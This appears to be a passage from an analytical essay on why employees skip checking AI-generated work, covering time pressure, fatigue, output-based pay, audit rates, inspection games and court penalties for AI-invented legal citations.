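Something like this may have happened at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. Gan reports that the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, so the conference's reviewing capacity was not fixed. But reviews have become shorter since a peak in 2022, and reviewers have become less confident in them. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, and the figures don't show that AI caused the change.

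Review capacity could also shrink in the long run. Gan argues that people learn to judge work partly by doing it, so if AI takes over junior staff's drafting, there may be fewer competent reviewers by the time those staff would have become senior. Gan says this prediction is untested.

### Matching faces against the clock

Time pressure limits how much people can check, and it might also make them more willing to accept an AI system's output. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this with 129 American adults recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer unaided, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the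 system was right 92.3% of the time.

Participants relied on the system more when they had less time. After seeing its verdict, they changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs with two seconds, 17.0% with five and 14.8% with ten. This was partly because their hurried first answers were worse, so those answers differed from the verdict more often. Average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, and the gain was larger with two seconds than with ten. Following the system was usually sensible, since participants who followed every verdict would have scored 92.3%.

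A reviewer's job, however, is to catch wrong verdicts. On the pairs the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell between their first and final answers by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium pressure and 31.1% under low pressure. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 28% correct would count as 44%. The differences between pressure levels were not statistically significant, and Hua and colleagues could not confirm their prediction that people would accept more of the system's errors under pressure.

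This doesn't rule out such an effect of pressure, because the system made only two errors in each condition, which makes a moderate difference hard to detect. The smaller fall under low pressure is consistent with pressure doing harm, but it could easily be due to chance. Hua and colleagues had also run an earlier version with different faces, and those results also leaned the way they predicted without reaching statistical significance.

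On the pairs the system got wrong, participants gave fewer correct answers when they had less time, counting first and final answers together. Seeing the wrong verdict lowered their accuracy further, but the size of that further drop did not detectably change with time pressure. An employer who wants errors stopped cares about the final answer, whether the reviewer got it wrong because the system misled her or because she had only glanced at the photographs.

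The experiment is also a limited guide to checking because the photographs had gone by the time the verdict appeared, so nobody could look again. Participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. It measured how people weigh a machine's verdict against their own hasty impression. The analyst, by contrast, can open the accounts after reading the draft and has to decide whether to spend the time. An X-ray experiment that Hua and colleagues cite is closer to her situation. In it, people with an automated aid searched the images less when they were under more time pressure. Hua and colleagues also suggest setting a time limit for a whole batch of faces, which would resemble a quota, and note earlier research in which an overall limit did more harm than a limit on each item.

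### Hand-washing over a hospital shift

Hand cleaning in hospitals provides field evidence on fatigue, and it resembles checking in several ways. Cleaning one's hands on entering or leaving a patient's room is secondary to treating the patient, much as checking is often secondary to getting the report out. The task is also repetitive, and an infection can rarely be traced to one missed wash.

*The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) covers 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, who had more than 13.7 million occasions to clean their hands. Badges tracked the caregivers' movements and sensors recorded whether they used the soap and sanitiser dispensers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Compliance with hand hygiene rules fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift, and fell more when the work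 was more intense or people had worked longer hours in the preceding week. Longer breaks between shifts raised compliance, especially for people whose compliance was low at the end of the previous shift.

Monitoring did not prevent the decline, even though the caregivers knew that the badges were tracking them. But the decline accounts for only a small part of the missed hand-washing. PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports compliance of about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. Staff skipped more than half of the occasions for hand-washing even when they were fresh.

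Dai told Knowledge at Wharton that the pattern may extend to other secondary tasks that need self-control, particularly when people keep switching between those tasks and their main work. Checking an AI draft fits that description, and people who approve an AI agent's actions may also look less closely as they receive more prompts. Tiredness might affect checking a ten-page report more than it affects hand cleaning, because the report needs concentration while cleaning one's hands takes seconds and no judgement.

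### Paying for output but not for checking

An employer can also discourage checking by rewarding something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. It uses the example of paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measured.

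In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort is equally tiring on every task, so a worker spends each hour on whichever task pays more. If finishing reports earns a bonus and checking earns nothing, she spends every hour finishing reports. She is willing to divide her time only if both pay the same. But the employer can't measure checking and therefore can't pay a bonus for it, so the best bonus for finishing reports may also be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employers could easily measure part of what they produce.

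The argument assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and, up to that point, don't mind how the employer wants them to divide it. It also assumes that the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove their result for a building contractor whose work is worth nothing to the homeowner without unmeasurable qualities such as attention to detail. If unchecked reports are still worth something, a small bonus for output might be reasonable.

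Even a small bonus can matter. If the analyst earns $5 for each finished report, checking every report reduces her output from 12 a day to an average of 9.6, and she loses $12 a day. On a fixed salary, she would lose no pay by checking.

Besides weakening the rewards for output, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A firm could pay one employee per AI draft she produces and give another a fixed salary to check the drafts. This would fail if the firm then judged the checker by how many drafts she cleared.

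### Two insurance companies

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reviewed claims. An algorithm checked whether Cigna accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a company doctor signed a denial. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

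Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial individually would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

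It is unclear how much the scorecard influenced the doctors, though it appears to have measured their output and not their checking. ProPublica did not report that their pay depended on it. If the former employees are right, Cigna had also designed the process so that nobody needed to open a file, and a doctor with no scorecard might have signed just as quickly.

Ross and Herman (2023), in the health news outlet STAT, described a different kind of target at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. NaviHealth's algorithm predicted how long patients would need in rehabilitation. Case managers gathered the medical records, ran the algorithm, and decided whether to press for more care or recommend that payment stop. A physician made the final decision.

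According to internal documents, case managers had a target of keeping their patients' total stay within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for 101. One patient who needed an extra five days would put the case manager over the target unless others left early.

This target penalises acting on a check, however little time the check takes. In the inequality, finding an error saves the reviewer from a later loss, but a case manager who found that the prediction was too short risked missing the target if she pressed for a longer stay. Reducing her caseload would not have removed her incentive to accept the prediction.

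Former employees told Ross and Herman that they risked being disciplined or fired if they missed the target. One said NaviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals, including that target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload.

UnitedHealth denied that NaviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to deny care, and said that medical directors made these decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria. NaviHealth said that the 1% target was one of several measures, and that it did not judge employees on the target alone or apply it to individual patients' care. The target's existence is not in dispute, but the evidence on how harshly managers enforced it comes mainly from three former case managers. A lawsuit over the algorithm, filed in November 2023, has survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information, according to *No, the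 UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026).

### Hours spent checking, and pressure to use AI

Many employers adopt AI to save time and may set their targets accordingly. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects several surveys suggesting that checking takes up much of the time saved. The figures below all come from companies that sell business software.

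| Vendor | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Foxit | Executives save 4.6 hours a week with AI and spend 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output. Other users save 3.6 hours and spend 3 hours 50 minutes. |
| Sage | 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification. |
| Workday | Correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor output uses up about 37% of the time that AI saves. |
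| Insightsoftware | 20% say that checking AI output frequently creates extra work, and 63% say it sometimes does. |

The figures from Foxit and Sage are hard to reconcile. Finance staff may check more than other people, or they may have counted checks they would have made without AI. Workday's figure covers repairing bad output rather than looking for errors. Respondents were also estimating their own time, and vendors have an interest in publicising a problem their products might solve.

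Even so, the Foxit figures show how an employer could easily set targets too high. A manager who hears that AI saves each employee 3.6 hours a week might raise targets by 3.6 hours' worth of work. This leaves no time for the 3 hours 50 minutes of checking, so employees can meet the new target only by working longer or checking less.

Employees may have reasons to overstate how much time AI saves. *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that workers feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped them. If a boss wants to see AI use, it becomes another measured output. Time spent checking makes the AI look less useful, so an employee who wants to impress has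 a reason to check less, or to hide the checking from the person who sets the targets. This is plausible, but the reports don't establish it.

Disclosing AI use can also count against employees. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the quality of the work. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. If a supervisor distrusts every AI-assisted report, whether or not it was checked, employees have little reason to check their reports and some reason to hide that they used AI.

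### Would more time lead to more checking?

People might spend any extra time on something other than checking, which is consistent with the inequality. At a 3% chance of error, a check is worth about 10 minutes to the analyst. If checking currently means giving up the equivalent of 30 minutes, and a lighter workload halves that to 15, she still won't check.

Some of the hospital evidence supports this objection. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* reports that compliance stayed at about 40% until staff had 30 occasions an hour to clean their hands, then fell by about 1% for each additional occasion. In *Getting the unexpected*, Scheithauer, Dangel and colleagues (2013) recorded every use of the hand-hygiene dispensers on a Swiss haematology ward for a year and found no association between use and workload, though they studied only one ward.

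Other hospital studies suggest that time does matter. *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* links fuller wards with lower compliance, but the study could not track individual staff and did not account for staffing ratios. In interviews for *Infection prevention behaviour among hospital nursing staff*, nurses said that stress and lack of time led them to rush or skip hygiene routines. That may be true, but stress and lack of time are also easy reasons to give.

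The experiments with AI also give the objection some support. The timer in Shaw and Nave's study did not make people accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers. In the face-matching experiment, giving people five times as long to look at the photographs raised final accuracy only from 77.6% to 79.8%.

The most likely explanation is that time matters a great deal up to the amount a proper check needs, and much less beyond it. The firm with 160 reports and 40 hours can't get them all properly checked by offering rewards. More time won't help a firm whose analysts have free afternoons and still don't open the accounts. A manager who doesn't know which situation applies could halve some reviewers' workload and log whether they open more sources. Chang-Chien and colleagues have designed an experiment with fabricated citations that should help answer the same question.

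How the employer provides the time also matters. If the analyst's workload falls but she still earns $5 per report, she can use the free hours to finish more reports. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning suggests setting aside an hour a day for checking, when she has no reports to finish and can't earn a bonus. She might still check carelessly, but she would no longer lose money by checking.

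## The likelihood of being audited

A reviewer with plenty of time may still skip a check if nobody is likely to trace a missed error to her. In the inequality, t is the chance that someone will. Clients sometimes find errors by accident, but an employer can raise t deliberately by auditing, which means going back over a sample of approved work. Audit likelihood is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that someone will later examine whether an approved item was right or whether she checked it.

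### Certainty and severity

The theory of how people respond to the chance of being caught comes from the study of crime. Cesare Beccaria, an eighteenth-century Italian philosopher, argued that a moderate punishment, if certain, makes a stronger impression than a cruel one. The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its modern form in 1968. In the simplest version of his model, people compare what they gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If only that product matters, a 1% chance of losing 2,000 minutes deters the analyst as much as a 10% chance of losing 200. An employer could then save money by auditing rarely and punishing harshly.

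Research on crime suggests this would work badly. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, for example, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18, but a study of individual criminal records found no detectable drop in offending at that age. Policing has clearer effects. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at places with a lot of crime reduced calls to the police about crime by 6% to 13%.

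One of Nagin's explanations is that an arrest harms a person whatever the sentence, because family and friends disapprove and the person loses standing. The analyst may likewise care more about her manager finding out that she signed a report she hadn't read than about any formal penalty. But Nagin warns that detection has to lead to something unpleasant. In an experiment with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

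Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as a chain of probabilities, from arrest through to sentence. The chance t that an error is found and traced to whoever signed the report can be broken down in a similar way. Suppose a firm audits 10% of reports, its auditors find 70% of the errors in those reports, and its records show who signed the report only half the time. Then t is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 3.5%. Recording who signed every report would double t to 7% with no extra audits.

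Visible surveillance deters some offences more than others. Nagin notes that when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. A skipped check is more like fraud than robbery, because someone walking past the analyst's desk can't tell it from a completed one. A manager's presence in the office is therefore a poor substitute for reviewing the analyst's work.

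### Auditing the result or the conduct

An auditor can check the result by comparing the approved report with the accounts, or examine the analyst's conduct by looking at logs and working notes to see whether the analyst opened the accounts.

Auditing results is weak when errors are rare, because most unchecked reports turn out to be fine. Suppose the analyst never checks anything. If a is the share of reports that the firm audits and e is the share that contain an error, the chance that at least one audit in N reports exposes an error is

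1 − (1 − a × e)^N

Suppose a reviewer signs 200 AI-written reports without checking them. If 2% of the reports contain an error and 5% are audited, the chance that at least one report with an error is audited is only 18%. For that chance to reach 90%, she would have to sign about 2,300 reports, or around nine months of work at 12 a day. If a better AI system cut the error rate to 0.2%, she would have to sign about 23,000 reports, which would take more than seven years.

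Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the auditor never misses an error. Finding an error also doesn't prove that the analyst skipped the check. If careful analysts catch 70% of errors, they still miss 30%, so an audit is only about three times as likely to find an error in the work of an analyst who never checks as in the work of one who does. Punishing every error would therefore punish many careful people.

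If the firm audits conduct, every unchecked report counts against the analyst, whether or not it contains an error. Her chance of being caught is then 1 − (1 − a)^N. This does not depend on the error rate, so a more accurate AI system does not lower it. At the same 5% audit rate, she has a 90% chance of being caught after only 45 reports, or about four days' work.

The penalty also has to be larger when a firm audits reports for errors than when it audits whether employees checked them. Suppose that 3% of drafts contain an error, a check finds it 70% of the time, and errors come to light only through audits of 5% of reports. To make a 10-minute check worthwhile for an employee, the penalty for a missed error would have to be equivalent to about 9,500 minutes of work, or four working weeks. If the firm instead audits whether the check was done, at the same 5% rate, a penalty of 200 minutes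 for skipping it is enough.

However, conduct is easy to fake. An analyst who knows that auditors look at the log can open the accounts, glance at them and sign. Auditors can make this harder by asking her to record which line she compared with which figure, though that makes each check take longer. They could also repeat the whole check, but that takes as much work as the original. The firm can also plant known errors in the work, which lets it audit results without waiting for rare natural errors.

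### The inspection game

How often the firm should audit depends on how often the analyst checks, which in turn depends on how often the firm audits. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose a check takes the analyst 10 minutes, and being caught skipping one is as bad for her as losing 200 minutes. An audit takes her manager 20 minutes, including the time to do any check she skipped. The firm loses an average of 500 minutes on a report that nobody checks, close to the figure in the earlier example. The table gives each side's loss in minutes.

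| | Manager audits | Manager does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst checks | Analyst 10, firm 20 | Analyst 10, firm 0 |
| Analyst skips | Analyst 200, firm 20 | Analyst 0, firm 500 |

If the analyst always checks the AI's output, an audit wastes 20 minutes of the manager's time, so he stops auditing. She can then save 10 minutes by skipping the check. Once she does, he has good reason to audit again, which gives her good reason to check.

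In the only stable outcome, the analyst skips some checks and the manager audits some reports. If the analyst skips 4% of her checks, an audit saves the firm an average of 20 minutes (4% of 500), which is how long the audit takes. If the manager audits 5% of reports, skipping a check loses the analyst an average of 10 minutes (5% of 200), which is how long the check takes. At these rates, neither can gain by changing what they do.

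If the firm doubles the penalty to 400 minutes, the manager responds by cutting the audit rate to 2.5%, and the analyst still skips 4% of her checks. Making audits quicker works better, since a 10-minute audit would halve the share of skipped checks to 2%.

A more accurate AI system gives the manager less reason to audit. If it reduces the average time lost to an unchecked report from 500 minutes to 50, the analyst can skip 40% of her checks before he finds an audit worthwhile.

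The model assumes that both sides know each other's habits and that the manager can change his mind at any time. If the firm could commit to auditing slightly more than 5% of reports, the analyst would always check. But the auditors would then find nothing month after month, and whoever controlled the budget would want to cut them.

A law can stop an organization from dropping checks because they have found nothing lately. US federal rules require laboratories that examine cervical smears for cancer to re-examine at least 10% of the cases a screener has called negative, with an exception for one-person laboratories. The rule covers negative cases because that is where missed cancers would be. Similarly, a firm that wants to know what its analysts miss has to audit the drafts they approved.

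The formula for auditing results gives a higher chance of detection here, because screeners examine so many slides. If 2% of slides were abnormal and a screener called every slide negative, re-examining 10% of the slides would have a 90% chance of exposing an error after the screener had examined about 1,150. A screener could examine that many in as little as 12 working days.

The same rules also limit workload. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat this maximum as a target. The work must be spread over at least eight hours, which leaves just under five minutes per slide at the maximum. In proposed revisions to New York State's standards, the state's public health laboratory would limit the number to 80 gynaecological slides, or six minutes each (Wadsworth Center, 2026).

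### Do people respond to the audit rate?

The best workplace experiment on this question comes from a company whose staff telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes how the company gave staff an incentive to invent pledges by paying bonuses based on the number of pledges, before any money arrived. As a safeguard, the company called back some of the supposed donors. If the number was disconnected or the person denied having pledged, the company recorded a "suspicious" bad call, told the employee at the end of the week and deducted the pledge from her bonus.

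Staff knew about the call-backs but not how many there were, so the company could change the audit rate that staff observed while still measuring what they did. At four of its 16 sites, it called back 25% of pledges but reported only some of the bad calls. At first, these reports implied audit rates of 0%, 2%, 5% and 10%, depending on the site. Neither staff nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

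When the visible audit rate was zero, the ratio of suspicious calls to verified pledges was about 3 percentage points higher than under 25% audits, a large increase given that the average ratio was about 2%. The effects at the other rates were smaller and did not grow steadily as auditing fell. Whether there appeared to be any audits seems to have mattered most.

Many employees did not take advantage of the lack of visible audits. At the site without them, 16 of the 39 staff surveyed (41%) made more suspicious calls in the second week than in the first. That figure is hard to interpret, because 9 of 27 (33%) did the same at the site where the visible audit rate had stayed at 10%. The typical employee made almost no suspicious calls in any week of the experiment, and a small minority made many.

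A single employee would have found it hard to tell that the audits had stopped. In an example from Nagin and colleagues, an employee reports 120 genuine pledges and four invented ones in a week, the company calls back 10%, and 8% of genuine pledges look suspicious by chance. She would still have a 25% chance of a week with no bad calls reported. If three colleagues in this position compared notes, the chance that none of them had a bad call under 10% auditing would be only about 1.6%. An employer who cuts audits might therefore go unnoticed for a while, but probably not for long if staff talk to each other.

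Among staff who expected to struggle to find another job, each suspicious call that the company failed to report was followed by 1.31 suspicious calls the next week, compared with 0.73 among those who thought they could easily find equivalent work. This result fits the simple theory less well, because the theory predicts that people with poor job prospects will be more careful, since dismissal would hurt them more. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some staff had poor prospects because they had trouble controlling their impulses, but they call this explanation speculative.

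The company randomly assigned audit rates to the four sites but did not randomly assign staff to them, so differences between the workforces could explain part of the result. The company also had high turnover and paid little more than its staff could earn elsewhere, so people with longer careers at stake might behave differently.

A larger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested stronger auditing as part of a package of reforms. Heavily polluting factories there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to report low emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. The low price suggests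 that auditors often wrote down plausible readings without taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. They allocated auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

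Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform probably didn't just attract more honest auditors. The factories also cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

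Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the effect of the repeat visits alone is unknown. They argue that each change would have been weak without the others. An auditor who depends on the factory for next year's contract still gains from a reputation for leniency, even if someone repeats a fifth of his readings.

False readings were also far more common than errors in most AI output. With 29% of readings false and 20% repeated, the formula gives a 90% chance of exposing an auditor within 39 readings. With a 2% error rate and the same share repeated, reaching the same chance would take about 575 readings. The Gujarat system would probably work much more slowly for a firm that used it to audit its analysts' reports, unless the firm also looked at the analysts' conduct.

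### From cheating to carelessness

The telephone staff who invented pledges, and any auditors who made up readings, knew they were being dishonest. An analyst who skims a draft and signs it may not feel she is cheating. This difference could make audits more or less effective at getting AI outputs checked than these experiments suggest.

Audits might matter more for checking than for fabrication, because people feel less guilty about skipping a check than about lying. Inventing a donor is a lie, which may be why so many of the telephone staff never did it. Not opening the accounts to check them on a busy afternoon is much easier to excuse, so a larger share of people might skip it once they realised that nobody was auditing them.

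An audit can deter only someone who considers it before deciding what to do. Like a bonus, it has little effect on an analyst who already feels sure of the draft or who misreads the accounts.

Hand cleaning in hospitals is a closer comparison, since most lapses there probably come from haste or forgetfulness. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) studied 71 hospital units that introduced badges recording whether each caregiver cleaned their hands. The units introduced the badges at different times over three years, which helped separate the badges' effect from general trends.

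UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that average use of the soap and sanitiser dispensers rose more than 60%, from 28.4 times per bed per day shortly before the badges arrived to 46 when they were introduced. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years, it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above the level before the badges. Caregivers without badges did not change their behaviour.

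Monitoring can therefore greatly change careless behaviour as well as dishonest behaviour. But staff still missed many opportunities even though the badges recorded every one, a far higher share than a firm auditing 5% of its reports would check. One possible reason is that being recorded had few consequences. Another is that someone hurrying between patients isn't thinking about the badge.

Staats and colleagues also found that the badges helped more in units with stronger norms of hand hygiene. If checking AI outputs works the same way, audits will help least in teams where hardly anyone checks, even though those teams need them most.

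### Hidden costs of monitoring

Some economists and psychologists argue that monitoring can reduce effort by showing people that their employer doesn't trust them. An analyst who used to check AI outputs because she took pride in her work might start doing only what the auditors look for.

The best-known evidence is a laboratory experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One participant decided how much to give up to benefit another, who could either leave the choice open or first impose a low minimum. Many people gave less when the other participant imposed the minimum than when they were free to give nothing. Replications have had mixed results, and some found only small effects of this kind. A minimum also differs from an audit because it removes an option instead of revealing what someone chose.

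*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort only above a certain level.

In the call centres, removing visible audits made behaviour worse on average, so any resentment of monitoring did not outweigh its deterrent effect. The effect was smaller among staff who thought relatively well of the company. In this group, each suspicious call that went unreported was followed by 0.89 the next week, compared with 1.60 among those who thought less well of the company. Treating staff fairly may make them less likely to exploit a gap in the audits, or some people may simply be more inclined both to think well of an employer and to behave honestly.

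In the hospital study, nine units stopped using the badges, and their hand hygiene fell below its level before monitoring began. Dispenser use in those units was 28.4 times per bed per day, compared with 35 before the badges, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The researchers suggest that years of external monitoring had crowded out the caregivers' own motivation. But the units did not stop at random, and whatever led them to abandon the badges, such as a change of management or a tight budget, might also have affected hand-washing.

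If the researchers are right, a temporary audit programme could leave a firm worse off than having none. The call-centre result also suggests that stopping audits completely is risky. An employer short of money might do better to keep auditing a few reports each month than to audit heavily for a year and then stop.

Monitoring one part of the work can also leave the rest unchanged or make it worse. In Gujarat, the firms that worked under both systems did not carry their more truthful reporting over to the factories where nobody repeated their readings. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers shift their effort towards whatever the employer measures. If auditors check only whether the analyst compared the figures, she may spend less time looking for a lawsuit that the draft left out.

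### Using AI as the auditor

AI could make auditing much faster. In the inspection game, cutting the time for an audit from 20 minutes to one minute would reduce the share of skipped checks from 4% to 0.2%. A firm might even audit every report. These estimates assume that the AI auditor catches errors as well as the manager does, which it may not. If it shares the blind spots of the system that wrote the draft, it will miss the same errors that a reviewer misses by trusting the draft.

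People may also behave differently when an AI system judges their work. In November 2024, Almog and colleagues paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. Participants earned an extra dollar for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Half knew that a person would rank the captions, and half knew that ChatGPT would.

Participants with the AI judge wrote longer captions than those with a human judge (251 characters on average, against 229) but spent less time on each one (85 seconds, against 94). They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for the human-judge group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, such as another AI tool.

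It is less clear whether the captions were worse. ChatGPT gave lower average scores to the group that expected an AI judge (6.05 out of 9 against 6.32), but human graders gave that group slightly higher scores (5.07 against 4.97). Both kinds of grader preferred longer captions, and when Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both rated the group with the AI judge lower. But expecting an AI judge led people to write longer captions, so this comparison leaves out one way in which their work was better, at least for an employer who wanted longer captions.

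The experiment tested writing rather than checking, and participants could not lose their jobs over a poor caption. Still, the doubling in pasted text is a reason for caution. An analyst who expects an AI system to audit her notes might ask another AI system to write them, leaving the firm with a record of a check she never made.

The savings are large enough that many firms will be tempted to use AI auditors anyway. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. Three graduate students graded the same captions in an average of 54 hours each, at a total cost of $6,480. A firm could spend some of the savings on having a person recheck a random sample of the work the AI auditor had passed. Participants said a high score would please them more if it came from a person, so some human auditing might also help keep them motivated.

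## Penalties and rewards

An audit changes little if nothing happens to the people whose errors it finds. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study in which the main reason service workers didn't validate AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. In the inequality, L is what a reviewer loses when someone traces a missed error to her. An employer can raise L by penalising reviewers for missed errors, or pay them for the errors they find.

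### Invented citations in court

Lawyers sometimes file documents that cite court decisions invented by AI systems. These filings are a good test of whether penalties get people to check AI outputs, because the penalties are public and an error the lawyer misses is unusually likely to be discovered. The judge can look up every cited case, and so can the opposing side, which wants to win.

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline in federal court in New York. Two lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, recounts that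 the judge punished them for standing by the citations as well as for the original mistake.

Some later penalties have been much harsher. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports on an Oregon case that the judge called a "notorious outlier". In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in one case $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026, partly for dishonesty about four invented cases.

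The typical penalty is far smaller. By October 2026, Charlotin's database held 587 US cases involving lawyers. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in only 158 of them (27%), with a median of $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116 (20%). Fines are not becoming more likely either. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases from 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Langham's figures include people without lawyers, and some of the newer cases may still lead to a fine.

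Would a $3,000 penalty be enough to make a lawyer check ChatGPT's citations? If her time is worth $300 an hour and each citation takes three minutes to look up, checking ten would take $150 of her time. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents. They found that 6.57% of the citations from GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, were to cases that didn't exist or had a different name. At that rate, about half of ten-citation briefs would contain at least one false citation.

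If the other side or the judge catches half of the briefs with false citations, the 30-minute check is worthwhile as long as getting caught would lose the lawyer the equivalent of more than about two hours' work. A 27% chance of a $3,000 fine is equivalent to losing nearly three hours' work, before counting the embarrassment, the clients she might lose and the risk of suspension. But if she believes only one brief in a hundred contains a false citation, getting caught would have to cost her $30,000, or 100 hours' work. Lawyers' beliefs about how often the AI makes mistakes may therefore matter more than the size of the fine.

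### Do rising counts show that penalties fail?

Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Liu and colleagues take the growth in false citations as evidence that well-publicised sanctions have not made people careful. They also cite judges who imposed heavier penalties because lighter ones had not deterred anyone.

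The growth is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of recorded cases is roughly

cases = F × u × r

where F is the number of AI-assisted filings, u is the share that contain a false citation nobody checked, and r is the share of those that a court writes about and the database picks up. Penalties are supposed to reduce u. If F tripled and r rose from 40% to 60%, the count would rise to 4.5 times its old level with no change in care. Even if penalties had halved u, the count would still more than double.

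AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too. *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (Robert, 2026) reports that judges have begun to admonish lawyers who fail to report their opponents' fake citations. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had kept quiet about fake citations or failed to notice them.

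In Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the 1,492 US cases in the database involved people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose and often can't afford a commercial legal database. Cases involving lawyers also rose, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, so people representing themselves don't account for the whole trend.

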